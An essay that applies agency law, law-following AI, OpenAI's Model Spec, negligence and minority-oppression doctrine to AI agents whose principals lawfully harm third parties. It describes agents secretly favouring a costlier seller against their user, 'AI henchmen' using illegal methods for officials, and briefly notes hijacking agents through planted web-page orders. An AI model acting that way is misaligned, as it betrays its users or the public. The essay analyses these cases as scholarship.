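# Protecting third parties when an AI agent serves a controlling principal

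## AI agents, principals and the people their instructions affect

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, spending money or changing records, to carry out someone's instructions. Its principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow. Lawyers used both terms long before software engineers did, in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Legal scholars and computer scientists are trying to work out how much of that law suits software. They have mostly worried about agents that fail their principals, for example by overspending or misreading a vague request. Another problem arises when an agent does exactly what its principal wants and harms someone else in a way that no law forbids.

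*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes bots that book restaurant tables so that their owners can resell the bookings. The restaurant's valued customers pay more for a table, and if nobody turns up, the restaurant also loses the evening's trade. If a user tells an AI agent to do this every morning in a city that does not prohibit it, the user profits at the expense of the restaurant and its regulars, who cannot tell the agent to stop.

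The user in this case is a controlling principal, meaning a principal whose instructions to the agent can affect people who cannot instruct it themselves. Those people are third parties. Lawyers often use that term only for whoever is on the other side of the agent's deal, which here is the restaurant. For AI agents, it has to cover anyone who is affected by the agent's actions and is not its principal, because the regular who can no longer get a table at the normal price never deals with the agent.

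One agent may have several principals. The booking agent might run on one company's model, inside another company's app, on behalf of a user. *Claude's new constitution* names three principals for Anthropic's Claude models: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on them, and the end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking in which every instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the instruction with higher authority when two conflict. Any of these parties can be the controlling principal. For example, a delivery company that deploys an agent to assign shifts is the controlling principal as far as its drivers are concerned, even if the model's developer set the outer limits on what the agent may do.

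### What an agent owes its principal

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship that arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. "Fiduciary" means that the agent must act for the principal's benefit, not the agent's own.

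Strictly speaking, an AI agent is not an agent in this sense. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent consensus on this point. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, but only "at present", and Kolt lists scholars who would already go further. Developers can use the rules of agency law without settling that dispute. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, do so by treating them as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They warn against giving software legal standing of its own, because companies could then use it to avoid responsibility.

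An agent's power to act depends on its authority. According to the American Law Institute, an agent with actual authority must reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. Principals rarely spell everything out, so authority includes whatever the agent can reasonably take as implied. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant at three in the afternoon to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because the document was urgent and the boss hadn't mentioned cost. If the boss had set a limit of $100, the assistant might have to cover the other $50.

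Under this objective test, a court asks what a reasonable agent would have thought the principal wanted. It does not consider what the restaurant could fairly expect.

Within that authority, the agent has what Kolt describes as a duty to comply with all lawful instructions, even harmful ones. AI developers have adopted a similar rule with more exceptions. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should obey users and developers unless the instruction falls into specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. Its examples of harmful instructions concern self-harm and violence, unlike the restaurant table example.

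The duty of loyalty covers situations that the principal's instructions don't address. If you send an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent may not bill you the full amount and keep the difference, even though you got the widgets at the price you named. Kolt lists the main prohibitions: an agent may not profit from the principal's transactions, support the other side in them, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidences for other ends. Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who served as Reporter for the Restatement, writes in a passage Kolt quotes that an agent may not exploit gaps in the principal's instructions to further its own interest "or that of a third party" without the principal's consent. An agent who interprets a vague instruction generously to spare an outsider may therefore breach this duty.

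Together, these duties imply that a human assistant in the reservation case should make the bookings. An assistant who finds the trade distasteful can resign, because the relationship rests on consent. An AI agent never consented, and whether it books or refuses depends on how its developers trained it.

### What the law gives third parties

Many of the protections for third parties concern contracts. If an agent discloses its principal and has authority to make the deal, the contract binds the principal and the third party but not the agent. If the agent hides the principal's name or existence, the third party can hold the agent to the contract too. This gives the agent a reason to disclose who the principal is, and disclosure lets the third party judge whether the principal can pay.

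Third parties can also rely on an agent's apparent authority. Someone with the title of Vice President of Operations, a business card and a purchase order looks able to sign a large contract, and the principal who supplied those things may have to honour the contract even without having authorised it. An agent who exceeds its authority is also liable to a third party who loses money as a result. Desai and Riedl explain that without such rules, principals would keep the profitable contracts, disown the rest, and soon find nobody willing to deal with their agents.

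When an agent commits a wrong, such as fraud or a negligent injury, the victim can usually sue the agent personally, even if the agent was following orders, and can often sue the principal as well. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* explains the whole field by the idea that principals must take the costs of acting through agents along with the benefits, and so cannot escape liability by using one. Air Canada tried to escape liability this way after its chatbot told a customer in 2022 about a discount that the airline did not mean to give. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected the argument.

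These rules help people who contract with the agent or whose legal rights it infringes, which excludes the diner who pays double for a table. To address reservation bots, Riedl and Desai propose that developers train agents to disclose whom they act for, so that a restaurant could welcome a regular's assistant and turn away a reseller. This would help the restaurant, and also the diner if the restaurant acted on the information. It would not help people whom an agent affects without any transaction that someone could refuse.

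### Loyalty and the wider public

Riedl and Desai find that computer science has too little theory about either loyalty or third parties. Its standard model includes only the agent and the programmer or user who gives it an objective. Developers know that they cannot write down every constraint, so they train models towards values, commonly summed up as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These values worked well enough for chatbots, which usually converse only with their user, but they are less adequate for an agent that buys and sells, because its transactions involve other people.

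In their main example, a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $500. The agent finds two sellers offering the same model and buys from the more expensive one, because the platform that runs the agent has told it to favour that seller. The user gets a phonograph within budget and never learns of the better offer. The agent hasn't visibly violated any of the usual three values, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

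In another version, there is no secret payment. The agent prefers the more expensive seller because that seller has pledged to help end animal cruelty, which fits the values the agent picked up in training. Riedl and Desai count this as disloyal too, since the developer's idea of harmlessness has cost the user money. They conclude that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to the principal except where an action would break the law, which means the agent would book the tables. Their argument is a serious objection to any scheme in which agents protect third parties.

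Kolt draws nearly the opposite lesson, that agents should promote a wider set of interests than their users', because an agent that runs an online shop solely in its owner's interests might practise unfair price discrimination or stock goods whose production does egregious environmental damage. Kolt leaves open whose interests those are and how an agent should trade them off. Desai and Riedl focus on this gap. Business theorists have long argued that managers should weigh the interests of everyone with a stake in a company, but Desai and Riedl reply that such weighing can end in paralysis without a ranking of whose preference counts.

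An agent cannot act on an instruction to consider everyone when somebody has to lose, which supports the case for loyalty up to the limit of the law. But such loyalty would not prevent the harm in the reservation case or any other lawful harm. To protect third parties, an agent would need a rule that prohibits more than the law does but requires much less than general benevolence.

### Why the usual controls may work poorly on software

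The rules for human agents don't have to cover everything in advance. People also respond to pay, supervision and the threat of punishment, which keep in check much of the behavior the rules don't cover. Kolt argues that none of the three is easy to apply to AI agents.

Incentives depend on self-interest. A company can align a manager's interests with its own by paying the manager in shares, but an AI agent has no use for shares. A developer could perhaps make the agent care about money, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt adds that an AI agent's failures often come from a lack of competence, which incentives can't fix. This point is quickly becoming weaker as agents improve. Desai and Riedl cite Anthropic's report that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026. But greater competence doesn't protect third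 parties when the task itself harms them.

People cannot keep up with an AI agent that takes thousands of rapid actions, some of them surprising and some hard to judge even afterwards. A principal who checked every action would also lose the benefit of delegating. Other AI systems could monitor the agent, though they may fail in the same ways. Someone must still act on the problems that monitoring finds.

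Enforcement may be harder against an AI agent than against a human one. A principal can dismiss a human agent, a court can fine or imprison them, and neighbours and colleagues can think less of them. Shutting down an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and fines, prison and disgrace would deter it only if it cared about money, liberty or reputation.

Desai and Riedl think this overlooks the checks that already restrain software in place of fear. AI agents reach shops and banks largely through APIs, the interfaces by which one program makes requests of another, and the company receiving a request decides whether to accept it. It can demand a verified account and a valid card, and the bank can decline a payment or reverse it later. This is a good answer to worries about an agent that buys a thousand pizzas by mistake, but a weaker one for the reseller's agent, which has an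 account and a valid card and passes every check.

Pay and supervision serve the principal, so if they worked perfectly, an agent told to resell restaurant tables would only get better at it. Human agents have been kept from harming third parties largely by the risk of being sued, getting a bad name or feeling embarrassed. If an AI agent faces none of these risks, the restraint has to come from the people behind it, through liability, or from the rules by which it decides what to do. Kolt, like Desai and Riedl, wants companies to answer for their agents. Liability works after the harm is done, and mainly where the law already recognises a wrong.

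### The parallel with minority owners

Company law has a possible model for such a rule. The model comes from outside agency law because, as Kolt notes, the Restatement does not regard shareholders and directors as true principals and agents. In a close corporation, a company with few owners and no ready market for its shares, two siblings might hold 70% and a third the rest. The two can stop the dividends, dismiss the third from a job in the business and raise their own salaries, all by lawful votes. The third cannot outvote them and can hardly sell, since few buyers want a minority stake in another family's firm. Many courts have responded by asking whether the majority unfairly defeated the minority's reasonable expectations. People affected by an AI agent can be stuck in much the same way. A tenant whose landlord uses an agent to schedule repairs and set rents has no say in its instructions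 and will not move house over each bad one. The restaurant is better placed because it can stop taking bookings online, as some restaurants do. The two situations are therefore most alike when the relationship lasts and leaving is difficult. The comparison is imperfect even then, because the third sibling put money into a shared venture, which most third parties have not done, and because the courts' demands apply to the siblings in control, whereas an AI agent only carries out a controller's wishes. It is therefore an open question whether an AI agent can use a test that courts built for the controllers of companies to decide when to refuse or limit a lawful instruction.

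## Existing rules for instructions that harm others

Company law would add little if existing rules for AI agents protected the diner and the tenant. Some legal scholars want agents to refuse illegal orders. Others want developers to use the law more widely, as a source of worked examples of how to act for other people. OpenAI publishes the rules it wants its own models to follow. Developers could also give agents the older rule from negligence law that people must take reasonable care not to injure others. All of these rules would stop agents from following some harmful instructions, but the reseller's instruction and a landlord's lawful order to raise every rent as far as the tenants will bear are hard cases for each of them.

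### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI agents should be loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law. A law-following AI refuses illegal actions even when its principal orders them. An action counts as illegal if it would be illegal for a human to do it, since the law does not yet forbid software to do anything.

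O'Keefe and colleagues are especially worried about governments. An official who wants to do something illegal on a large scale needs subordinates to carry it out, some of whom may refuse. They fear that AI agents would be much more willing to obey, or would choose illegal methods themselves to reach their principal's goal. They call such agents "AI henchmen" and think that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to tyranny. Suing afterwards is a weak remedy, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state. So they want the limit on illegal actions built into the agent, to complement liability for the people who deploy it.

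O'Keefe and colleagues propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents. At present, legislators and judges always direct their commands at human beings. They regulate a company by regulating the people who act for it, and an animal can't break the law. Under the proposal, an AI agent need not become a legal person. It could have a duty not to commit fraud without gaining any right to own property or to sue, and the company that deployed it could remain liable as before. This addresses most of Desai and Riedl's worry that companies would use an agent's legal standing to avoid responsibility.

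Earlier scholars mostly imagined that programmers would code a few fixed rules, such as traffic laws, into a system before releasing it. This works badly for laws that depend on words like "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues think AI progress has removed much of this obstacle, because models can now read statutes and cases in ordinary language and search for changes in the law. They expect future agents to consult lawyers in hard cases.

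They also want obedience to the law to be one of the agent's basic drives. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of the consequences of breaking it. If Kolt is right that fines and prison mean nothing to an AI agent, the agent would lack even that reason to obey the law.

One difficulty with applying human law to software is that many offences depend on a state of mind. A false statement, for example, is usually fraud only if the speaker knew it was false or didn't care. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss the objection that applying such laws to software treats it too much like a person. Comparing the agent with a human in its place helps in judging the outward act, but someone still has to decide what that human would have known. It is also unclear how much of the law the agent should follow. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents in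 high-stakes settings to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but they leave open exactly when the law should require such agents. An agent that complied as rigorously with every minor regulation might refuse a lot of work that nobody wants it to refuse.

None of this affects the reseller, who has broken no law. Since 2025, New York State has barred third-party services from selling restaurant bookings without the restaurant's agreement. A law-following agent that ran such a service would have to stop in New York but could continue in a state without a similar law, even though diners lose the same thing in both places.

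Courts have sometimes considered a harm and allowed it. In *Bradford Corporation v Pickles* (1895), a landowner had begun to drain the underground water that fed a city's waterworks, apparently to get the city to buy his land. The House of Lords held that he was entitled to do this, and that a bad motive did not make a lawful act unlawful. An AI agent that managed the land and refused only unlawful instructions would have dug the drain.

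There is still a good reason to have agents refuse only unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that aligning agents with the law is more legitimate than aligning them with values. Legislators and courts answer to the public in ways that AI developers do not. If agents refused lawful orders because their developer thought them unfair, a private company would in effect be legislating for everyone who used its products. Anyone proposing a rule to protect third parties from lawful harm needs to answer this argument.

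### Legal alignment

In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) thinks scholars have made too little use of the law. Most have used it only to fault developers for aligning systems badly. Boeglin would also use it to teach models how to act. Courts have spent centuries working out how people should act on behalf of others and around them, and have written down their answers in a form that a model can learn from.

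Boeglin divides the problem of aligning an AI system into control, orientation, divination and ethics, and illustrates them with a hotel booking. A user asks ChatGPT for a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on May 30, 2027, the day of the Indianapolis 500. The highest-rated hotel with a vacancy charges $1,000, and an equally good one in neighbouring Indianapolis is much cheaper.

Control means keeping the agent to its task while leaving it enough freedom to be useful. Lawyers do this with agency law's rules on authority, obedience and loyalty. Orientation concerns whose aims the agent serves, in this case the user's. Divination means working out what the user wants from what they have said and done. The agent might consider past bookings and ordinary commercial practice, much as a judge does when reading a vague contract. Ethics covers the limits on how the agent pursues the user's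 aims, and the orders it should disregard. The agent may not blackmail the hotelier, hack the booking system or harass other guests until they cancel, even if the user wouldn't mind.

Suppose the user instead tells the agent to book every vacant room in Speedway and resell them to race fans. The user has authorised the bookings and the agent has understood the order, so control and divination are not a problem. The ethical prohibitions that Boeglin draws on come from constitutional, criminal and administrative law, and buying up hotel rooms usually violates none of them. Orientation is more promising because Boeglin includes in it how much a person owes to society when their conduct may create externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. How much this helps the race fans depends on which externalities the law recognises, and the law is much stricter about injuries than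 about high prices.

Having the agent confirm important steps with the user would not help either, because the user would say yes. Boeglin describes such confirmation as ChatGPT's early approach to making purchases.

Boeglin expects critics to object that the law is flawed, incomplete, burdensome and centred on humans. Incompleteness matters most for lawful harm, and the idea of the law as a coach suggests a partial answer. Lawyers routinely fill gaps in the law by reasoning from decided cases and applying open terms such as good faith. An agent trained on their work could do the same when no rule fits its situation.

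This works if the gap is an oversight. Legislators may not have thought about software that can book every table in a city within seconds of its release. It doesn't work for the drained waterworks, because the judges considered the harm and still allowed the landowner to dig. The agent would also have to know which part of the law to learn from. It would learn from cases about agents to carry out the reseller's order, but from cases about majority owners that control over other people's interests can bring duties towards them. The coach metaphor gives no way to choose between these lessons.

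*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Boeglin, Kolt, O'Keefe and fourteen other scholars, maps the wider field. It calls on researchers to design systems that comply with legal rules, to adapt lawyers' methods of interpreting texts, and to use legal concepts as a blueprint for solving problems of trust and cooperation. Law-following AI mainly concerns compliance. A company-law test for AI agents would instead borrow a legal concept, since no statute requires a landlord's agent to treat tenants like minority owners. The argument from legitimacy is weaker for a borrowed concept than for a binding rule because, although judges developed the concept in public, nobody with public authority decided to apply it to tenants.

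### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec. In its own tests, OpenAI found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in five levels. Root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and no one can override them in a conversation. Next are system instructions from OpenAI, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then those from users. Guidelines rank last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

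When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. The model should also ignore any instruction that looks like a mistake. But if two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing by default.

OpenAI limits root rules to what it thinks necessary for a very broad range of users, because it expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure. Most of these rules prohibit conduct that could contribute to a catastrophe, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the ranking of instructions. OpenAI also sets red lines for all uses of its models, including help with violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse, persecution and mass surveillance.

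One of the red lines, OpenAI's promise not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", might cover some lawful harms. A model would be stretching the phrase if it relied on it to refuse to book all the good restaurant tables every morning. Those bookings do exclude people at scale, in a sense, but the phrase appears beside manipulation and the erosion of civic participation, in a commitment to keep humanity in control of AI.

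Third parties have no place in the ranking. OpenAI gives no authority to quoted text or tool outputs, including what an agent reads on a website. If a restaurant's booking page has a notice against resale, the agent can treat the notice as information and need not obey it, unless ignoring it would break the law. This is generally sensible, because otherwise anyone could hijack an agent by planting orders on a web page. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a small exception, added in October 2025, that lets a model treat a tool's output as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A regular's assistant might therefore respect the notice, but the reseller's would have no reason to, because the reseller intends to resell.

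OpenAI had introduced two principles for agents a month earlier. An agent must stay within the actions, goals and costs the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, as a consultant keeps to an agreed scope of work. It must also control its side effects, including those on people who are not users. OpenAI says the agent should prefer reversible actions, disrupt as little as it can, and minimise and disclose any effects it cannot undo.

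The duty on side effects protects people an agent would otherwise hurt by accident. If a landlord wants a tap fixed quickly, the agent shouldn't have the water cut off for the whole building when closing one valve would do. The duty offers much less protection when the principal profits from the harm. The reseller's bookings are valuable because other people can't get a table, and the landlord's extra income is money the tenants lose.

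The same revision added a section called "No other objectives", which bars the model from pursuing goals not given in its instructions, including acting as an enforcer of law or morality. The model can refuse to help with a crime but should not try to stop one itself, so an agent can still protect third parties by refusing. However, an agent that refused lawful orders whenever it thought them unfair would be close to having a moral goal of its own. In March 2026, OpenAI defended this part of its approach by arguing that models should follow the ranking and not decide for themselves what is good for society.

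The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The company has therefore reorganised the rules around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Some of these changes look better for third parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms.

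In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The red lines are unchanged, and the ranking is fundamentally the same. The duty to control side effects has moved from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. Either way, the person whose instruction causes the harm can waive the protection against it. OpenAI added the rule on social norms as a default, so a principal can presumably override that too.

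The new version encourages the model to raise consequences the user may have overlooked and to help the user reflect, but Mowshowitz reads OpenAI as leaving the final decision, even a foolish one, with the human. An agent could warn the reseller that regular customers will lose their tables. If the reseller answers that this is the point, the agent has no clear grounds to refuse.

### Reasonable care

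OpenAI's mention of foreseeable consequences resembles the test for negligence. A person who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates. A court decides whether there was a breach by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's position.

Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. A person who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

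An AI agent could make this comparison before it acts. Suppose a landlord tells it to put off a boiler inspection, which saves $200. If the delay creates a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the tenants $50,000, the expected loss is $500. That is more than the saving, so the agent should not go along with the delay. In practice the agent would have to estimate these figures, and courts usually reason about them loosely too. A major advantage of the rule is that it gives an extra dollar of risk to the tenants the same weight as an extra dollar of cost to the landlord, even though the tenants have no say in the agent's instructions.

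Negligence is part of tort law, so an agent that followed all of tort law would already take reasonable care. If reasonable care is a separate rule, the agent itself weighs the risk in each case instead of looking for a statute or precedent that settles the matter.

It still doesn't protect the diner, because courts usually restrict the duty of care to physical injury and property damage, and are reluctant to compensate people who have lost only money. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors in England damaged a cable and left a steel factory without power. The owners recovered for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit they would have made on it, but not for the batches they couldn't melt until the power returned. There are exceptions, such as careless advice from a professional on whom someone relied, but none obviously fits a diner who pays too much for dinner or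 a tenant whose rent goes up.

Hand's formula works poorly in these cases even without the restriction. The only precaution against the diner's loss is to leave the table alone, and the burden of that precaution is the reseller's lost profit. If the diner pays an extra $100 and the reseller gains $100, then B equals P × L and the reseller is not negligent. The formula is good at identifying waste, where a precaution would have cost much less than the accident it prevented. It doesn't settle who should have the money when the principal's gain is simply the third party's loss.

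Telling an agent to avoid every loss it can foresee, financial or not, would go much too far. A new bakery foreseeably takes customers from the old one across the street, so an agent following this rule could not help plan the new shop. Most people think the old baker has to put up with competition, and many would say the regular diner has a better complaint. The two losses are equally foreseeable, so an agent would need some other way to tell them apart.

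### How far each rule reaches

The rules differ most in how they treat harm that a principal intends and no law forbids.

| Rule | What triggers refusal | Whose interests count | What the agent must judge | Lawful harms left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | An action that would be illegal if a human did it | The principal's, within limits that protect others only as far as the law does | Which laws apply and what they mean | All of them, including table resale where no statute forbids it |
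| Legal alignment | Illegality, lack of authority, or a limit learned from legal practice | The principal's first, and society's when conduct puts costs on outsiders | Which part of the law to learn from when no rule fits | Harms that courts have considered and allowed, such as draining a city's water; others depend on the lesson chosen |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | A conflict with a root rule, including the red lines and applicable law | Those of OpenAI, developers and users through the ranking; other people's through prohibitions and defaults | Foreseeable consequences, social norms and when to warn the user | Harms that the principal insists on and no root rule covers, such as steep rent increases |
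| Reasonable care | A foreseeable risk that would cost less to prevent than to leave alone | Those of anyone within the duty of care, usually people at risk of injury or property damage | The probability and size of the loss, and the burden of preventing it | Most purely financial losses, especially where the principal gains what the third party loses |

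## Minority oppression and the reasonable expectations standard

Judges in company cases have long dealt with intentional harm that no rule forbids. In most American states and many other countries, minority owners can ask a court to act against those in control for harming them unfairly, even if each step was formally lawful. American lawyers usually call this claim oppression, and British lawyers call it unfair prejudice. Unfair harm is hard to tell from the ordinary disadvantage of losing a vote, and many American courts use the reasonable expectations standard to distinguish the two.

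### How a squeeze-out works

In a squeeze-out, or freeze-out, those in control of a company cut off a minority owner's income and influence, often to buy the owner's shares cheaply. Moll and Ragazzo (2023), in *Dissension in the Closely Held Corporation*, explain that small American companies tend to pay out profits as salaries because they can deduct reasonable salaries, but not dividends, from their taxable income. An owner who loses their job at such a company may therefore lose the whole return on their investment.

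Suppose the family firm in which two siblings hold 70% of the shares makes $300,000 a year before paying the three siblings, who all work there and draw $100,000 each. The two then vote the third off the board and out of the job, hire a replacement for $50,000 and raise their own salaries to $125,000. These salaries use up the $300,000, so the third still owns 30% of the company but receives nothing from it. A year later the other two offer $40,000 for the shares. The third can refuse, but would still receive no income from the company.

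A shareholder in a listed company could leave by selling on the stock market, but the third sibling's most likely buyer is the majority. According to Moll and Ragazzo, no American state lets minority owners make the company buy their shares on demand unless an agreement gives them that right. Closing the company voluntarily usually takes a majority vote.

Ordinary company law does little to help minority shareholders. Directors owe fiduciary duties to the company, but under the business judgment rule courts largely defer to decisions made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. Judges are especially reluctant to reopen decisions about hiring, pay and dividends.

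### Majority rule and private agreements

There are good reasons to let the majority decide. A company has to set wages and choose between paying dividends and buying equipment, and if every owner had a veto, any one of them could hold up the rest. People who dislike this arrangement can try to protect themselves before they invest by asking for an employment contract, a promise to buy back their shares, or a rule that major decisions must be unanimous.

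American courts used to refuse to enforce many such agreements. *Against Contractual Formalism in Shareholder Oppression Law* (Means and Moll, 2024) describes *McQuade v. Stoneham* (1934), in which a minority shareholder had invested only after being guaranteed his post and salary. He lost both after falling out with the majority owner. New York's highest court agreed that he had a grievance but held the guarantee void because it took decisions away from the board of directors. Two years later, the same court enforced a similar agreement with an owner who had revealed a secret formula in return for a secure job and a share of the profits. Legislatures eventually amended their company statutes to allow such agreements.

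Small investors still rarely use it. Means and Moll point out that many of them are relatives or friends who rely on trust. Asking a brother for a written promise not to fire you is awkward when you are starting a business together. A tailored agreement may also cost more than a new venture can afford, and few people can foresee a quarrel twenty years away. Courts that wanted to help these owners needed a standard that did not depend on a signed contract.

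### Ebrahimi, Meiselman and Kemp & Beatley

*Ebrahimi v Westbourne Galleries* (1972), a leading House of Lords case, concerned a London carpet business. Shokrollah Ebrahimi and Asher Nazar had run it as equal partners since about 1945. In 1958 they turned it into a company and took 500 shares each, and soon afterwards each gave 100 shares to Nazar's son George. All three were directors, and the company paid out all its profits as directors' remuneration. In August 1969 the Nazars, who now held 600 of the 1,000 shares, voted Ebrahimi off the board. Both the Companies Act and the company's articles, the rules its owners had agreed to, allowed this. Ebrahimi kept his 40% of the shares but lost his share of the profits, because the company had never paid a dividend.

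The trial judge rejected a claim of oppression under the statute of the time. But he ordered the company closed under a provision that allowed this where it was "just and equitable". The Court of Appeal reversed the order, and the House of Lords restored it. The company's lawyers had argued that the articles were a contract and that courts should not excuse people from their contracts.

Lord Wilberforce accepted that in most companies the articles of association settle the matter. But he held that the individuals behind a company may have expectations of and obligations to one another that the corporate structure does not extinguish. He relied on equity, the branch of English law that restrains people from using strict legal rights in bad faith. In *O'Neill v Phillips* (1999), the House of Lords repeated three features that he thought commonly justify this restraint: a personal relationship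 of mutual confidence, an understanding that some or all of the owners will help run the business, and restrictions on selling the shares.

American courts made reasonable expectations a separate test. The North Carolina Court of Appeals' *Meiselman v. Meiselman* (1982) concerned two brothers, Michael and Ira, whose parents had given or left them shares in companies that owned cinemas and other property. Ira had control, and FindLaw's *Pay "Fair" Value For Minority Shares Or Risk Dissolution* recounts that he fired Michael and excluded him from all benefits. In 1983, the state's Supreme Court held that the "rights or interests" protected by the company statute included a minority owner's reasonable expectations.

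In North Carolina, an expectation counts only if the other owners knew of it or assumed it, and went along with it. The court looked at the whole history of the relationship, since expectations can change as people work together. The claimant must also show that the expectation was frustrated through no fault of their own. LexBlog's *No Meiselman Claim for the Not-So-Closely-Held Business* (2010) reports a later ruling that such claims become less suitable as a company acquires more shareholders and more formal governance.

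The most influential wording of the standard comes from the New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Kemp & Beatley* (1984). The company made table linens and had eight shareholders, two of whom had worked there for 42 and about 35 years. During that time it distributed its earnings in proportion to shareholdings, as dividends or as "extra compensation". Around the time the two men left, the company began to base the extra pay on services instead, so they received nothing, although together they held just over 20% of the shares.

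The court held that controllers commit oppression only when they substantially defeat a minority owner's expectations that, viewed objectively, were both reasonable in the circumstances and central to the owner's decision to join the venture. The owner's disappointment alone is not enough. Judges should therefore investigate what the majority knew, or should have known, about the owner's expectations on joining. Unlike the objective test in agency law, this one protects the people whom the controllers' decisions affect.

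The two former employees won because the company's principals had all understood that the extra pay came with the shares. They had less success with a second expectation, that the company would buy the shares of anyone who left the company. A referee who had heard the witnesses for the trial court found that the company had such a policy, but the Court of Appeals would not rely on that finding because the referee had considered the evidence about the policy only as background.

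Because the controllers had proposed no milder remedy, the court upheld an order to dissolve the company unless someone bought the two men's shares at fair value. It added that the law would not protect an owner who provoked the mistreatment in bad faith to force a dissolution.

### Finding an expectation in what people did

Most of these disputes would be ordinary contract cases if the owners had written everything down, but judges usually have to infer an understanding from conduct. Means and Moll repeat an example in which several people put large sums into a company and leave their old jobs to work there. The company pays no dividends and distributes its profits as salaries. Even without a written promise, it is fair to infer that they all understood a job to be part of what they had paid for.

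The same inference can fail on slightly different facts. Means and Moll describe a dismissed employee who acquired his shares after the company hired him. The company had no general policy linking shares to jobs, and no other shareholder expected a job because of the shares. The court found that he had no reasonable expectation of keeping his job.

In *Manere v. Collins* (2020), a Connecticut court listed considerations for deciding whether an owner's expectation is reasonable. They include whether the expectation contradicts a written agreement, and whether it was central to the owner's decision to join or has long been central to staying. The other owners must have known of it and at least tacitly accepted it. It should also be consistent with what all the owners expected, including how they expected the claimant to behave, and be otherwise reasonable. The claimant had misappropriated funds,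 which made any expectation of continued employment unreasonable.

A shareholder's reasonable expectations can extend beyond money and jobs. In a 2019 New York case, the court found that a female shareholder could reasonably expect the men who formed the majority to treat her with the same dignity and respect they showed one another.

The second condition in *Kemp & Beatley* causes trouble when expectations arise after someone has joined. Moll (2002), in *Shareholder Oppression & Reasonable Expectations*, imagines a company with one owner holding 60% and two holding 20% each. At first it needs only two managers, so one of the minority owners does not work there. Six months later the company needs a third manager, and that owner takes the post with everyone's support. Twenty years later the majority owner removes both minority owners from management without good reason. A court that looked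 only at expectations held at the time of investment would protect only the minority owner who was a manager from the start, although both had done much the same work for two decades.

Inherited shares raise a harder problem, because the heir may never have decided to invest. In another of Moll's examples, a founder leaves shares to a daughter, who takes over the founder's old job with the majority owner's approval. After some years the majority owner dismisses her without good reason. She put in no money and never bargained with the majority owner over her entry.

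Moll considers three ways to treat such owners. A court could hold that they have no specific expectations, such as a right to a job. It could give them only the expectations of the person they got the shares from. Or it could protect any specific expectations they can prove, which is the approach Moll defends. The daughter can point to years of work with the majority's approval as evidence of what Moll calls an investment bargain, an understanding about what a minority owner will receive. The founder's intent is relevant evidence but does not bind the next generation. Moll's approach seems better than passing expectations on with the shares, which could entitle an heir to a management post without any sign that the other owners had agreed.

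Some expectations may not need such a history. Moll and Ragazzo quote *Baur v. Baur Farms* (2013), in which the Iowa Supreme Court said that every shareholder may reasonably expect a proportional share of the company's gains. This expectation comes with the shares, however the owner acquired them. But Moll's approach protects only shareholders, and it requires an understanding with the majority for anything more specific than a fair return. Canadian courts have gone further by considering the expectations of non-owners, as in *BCE v 1976 Debentureholders*.

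### Lord Hoffmann's narrower version

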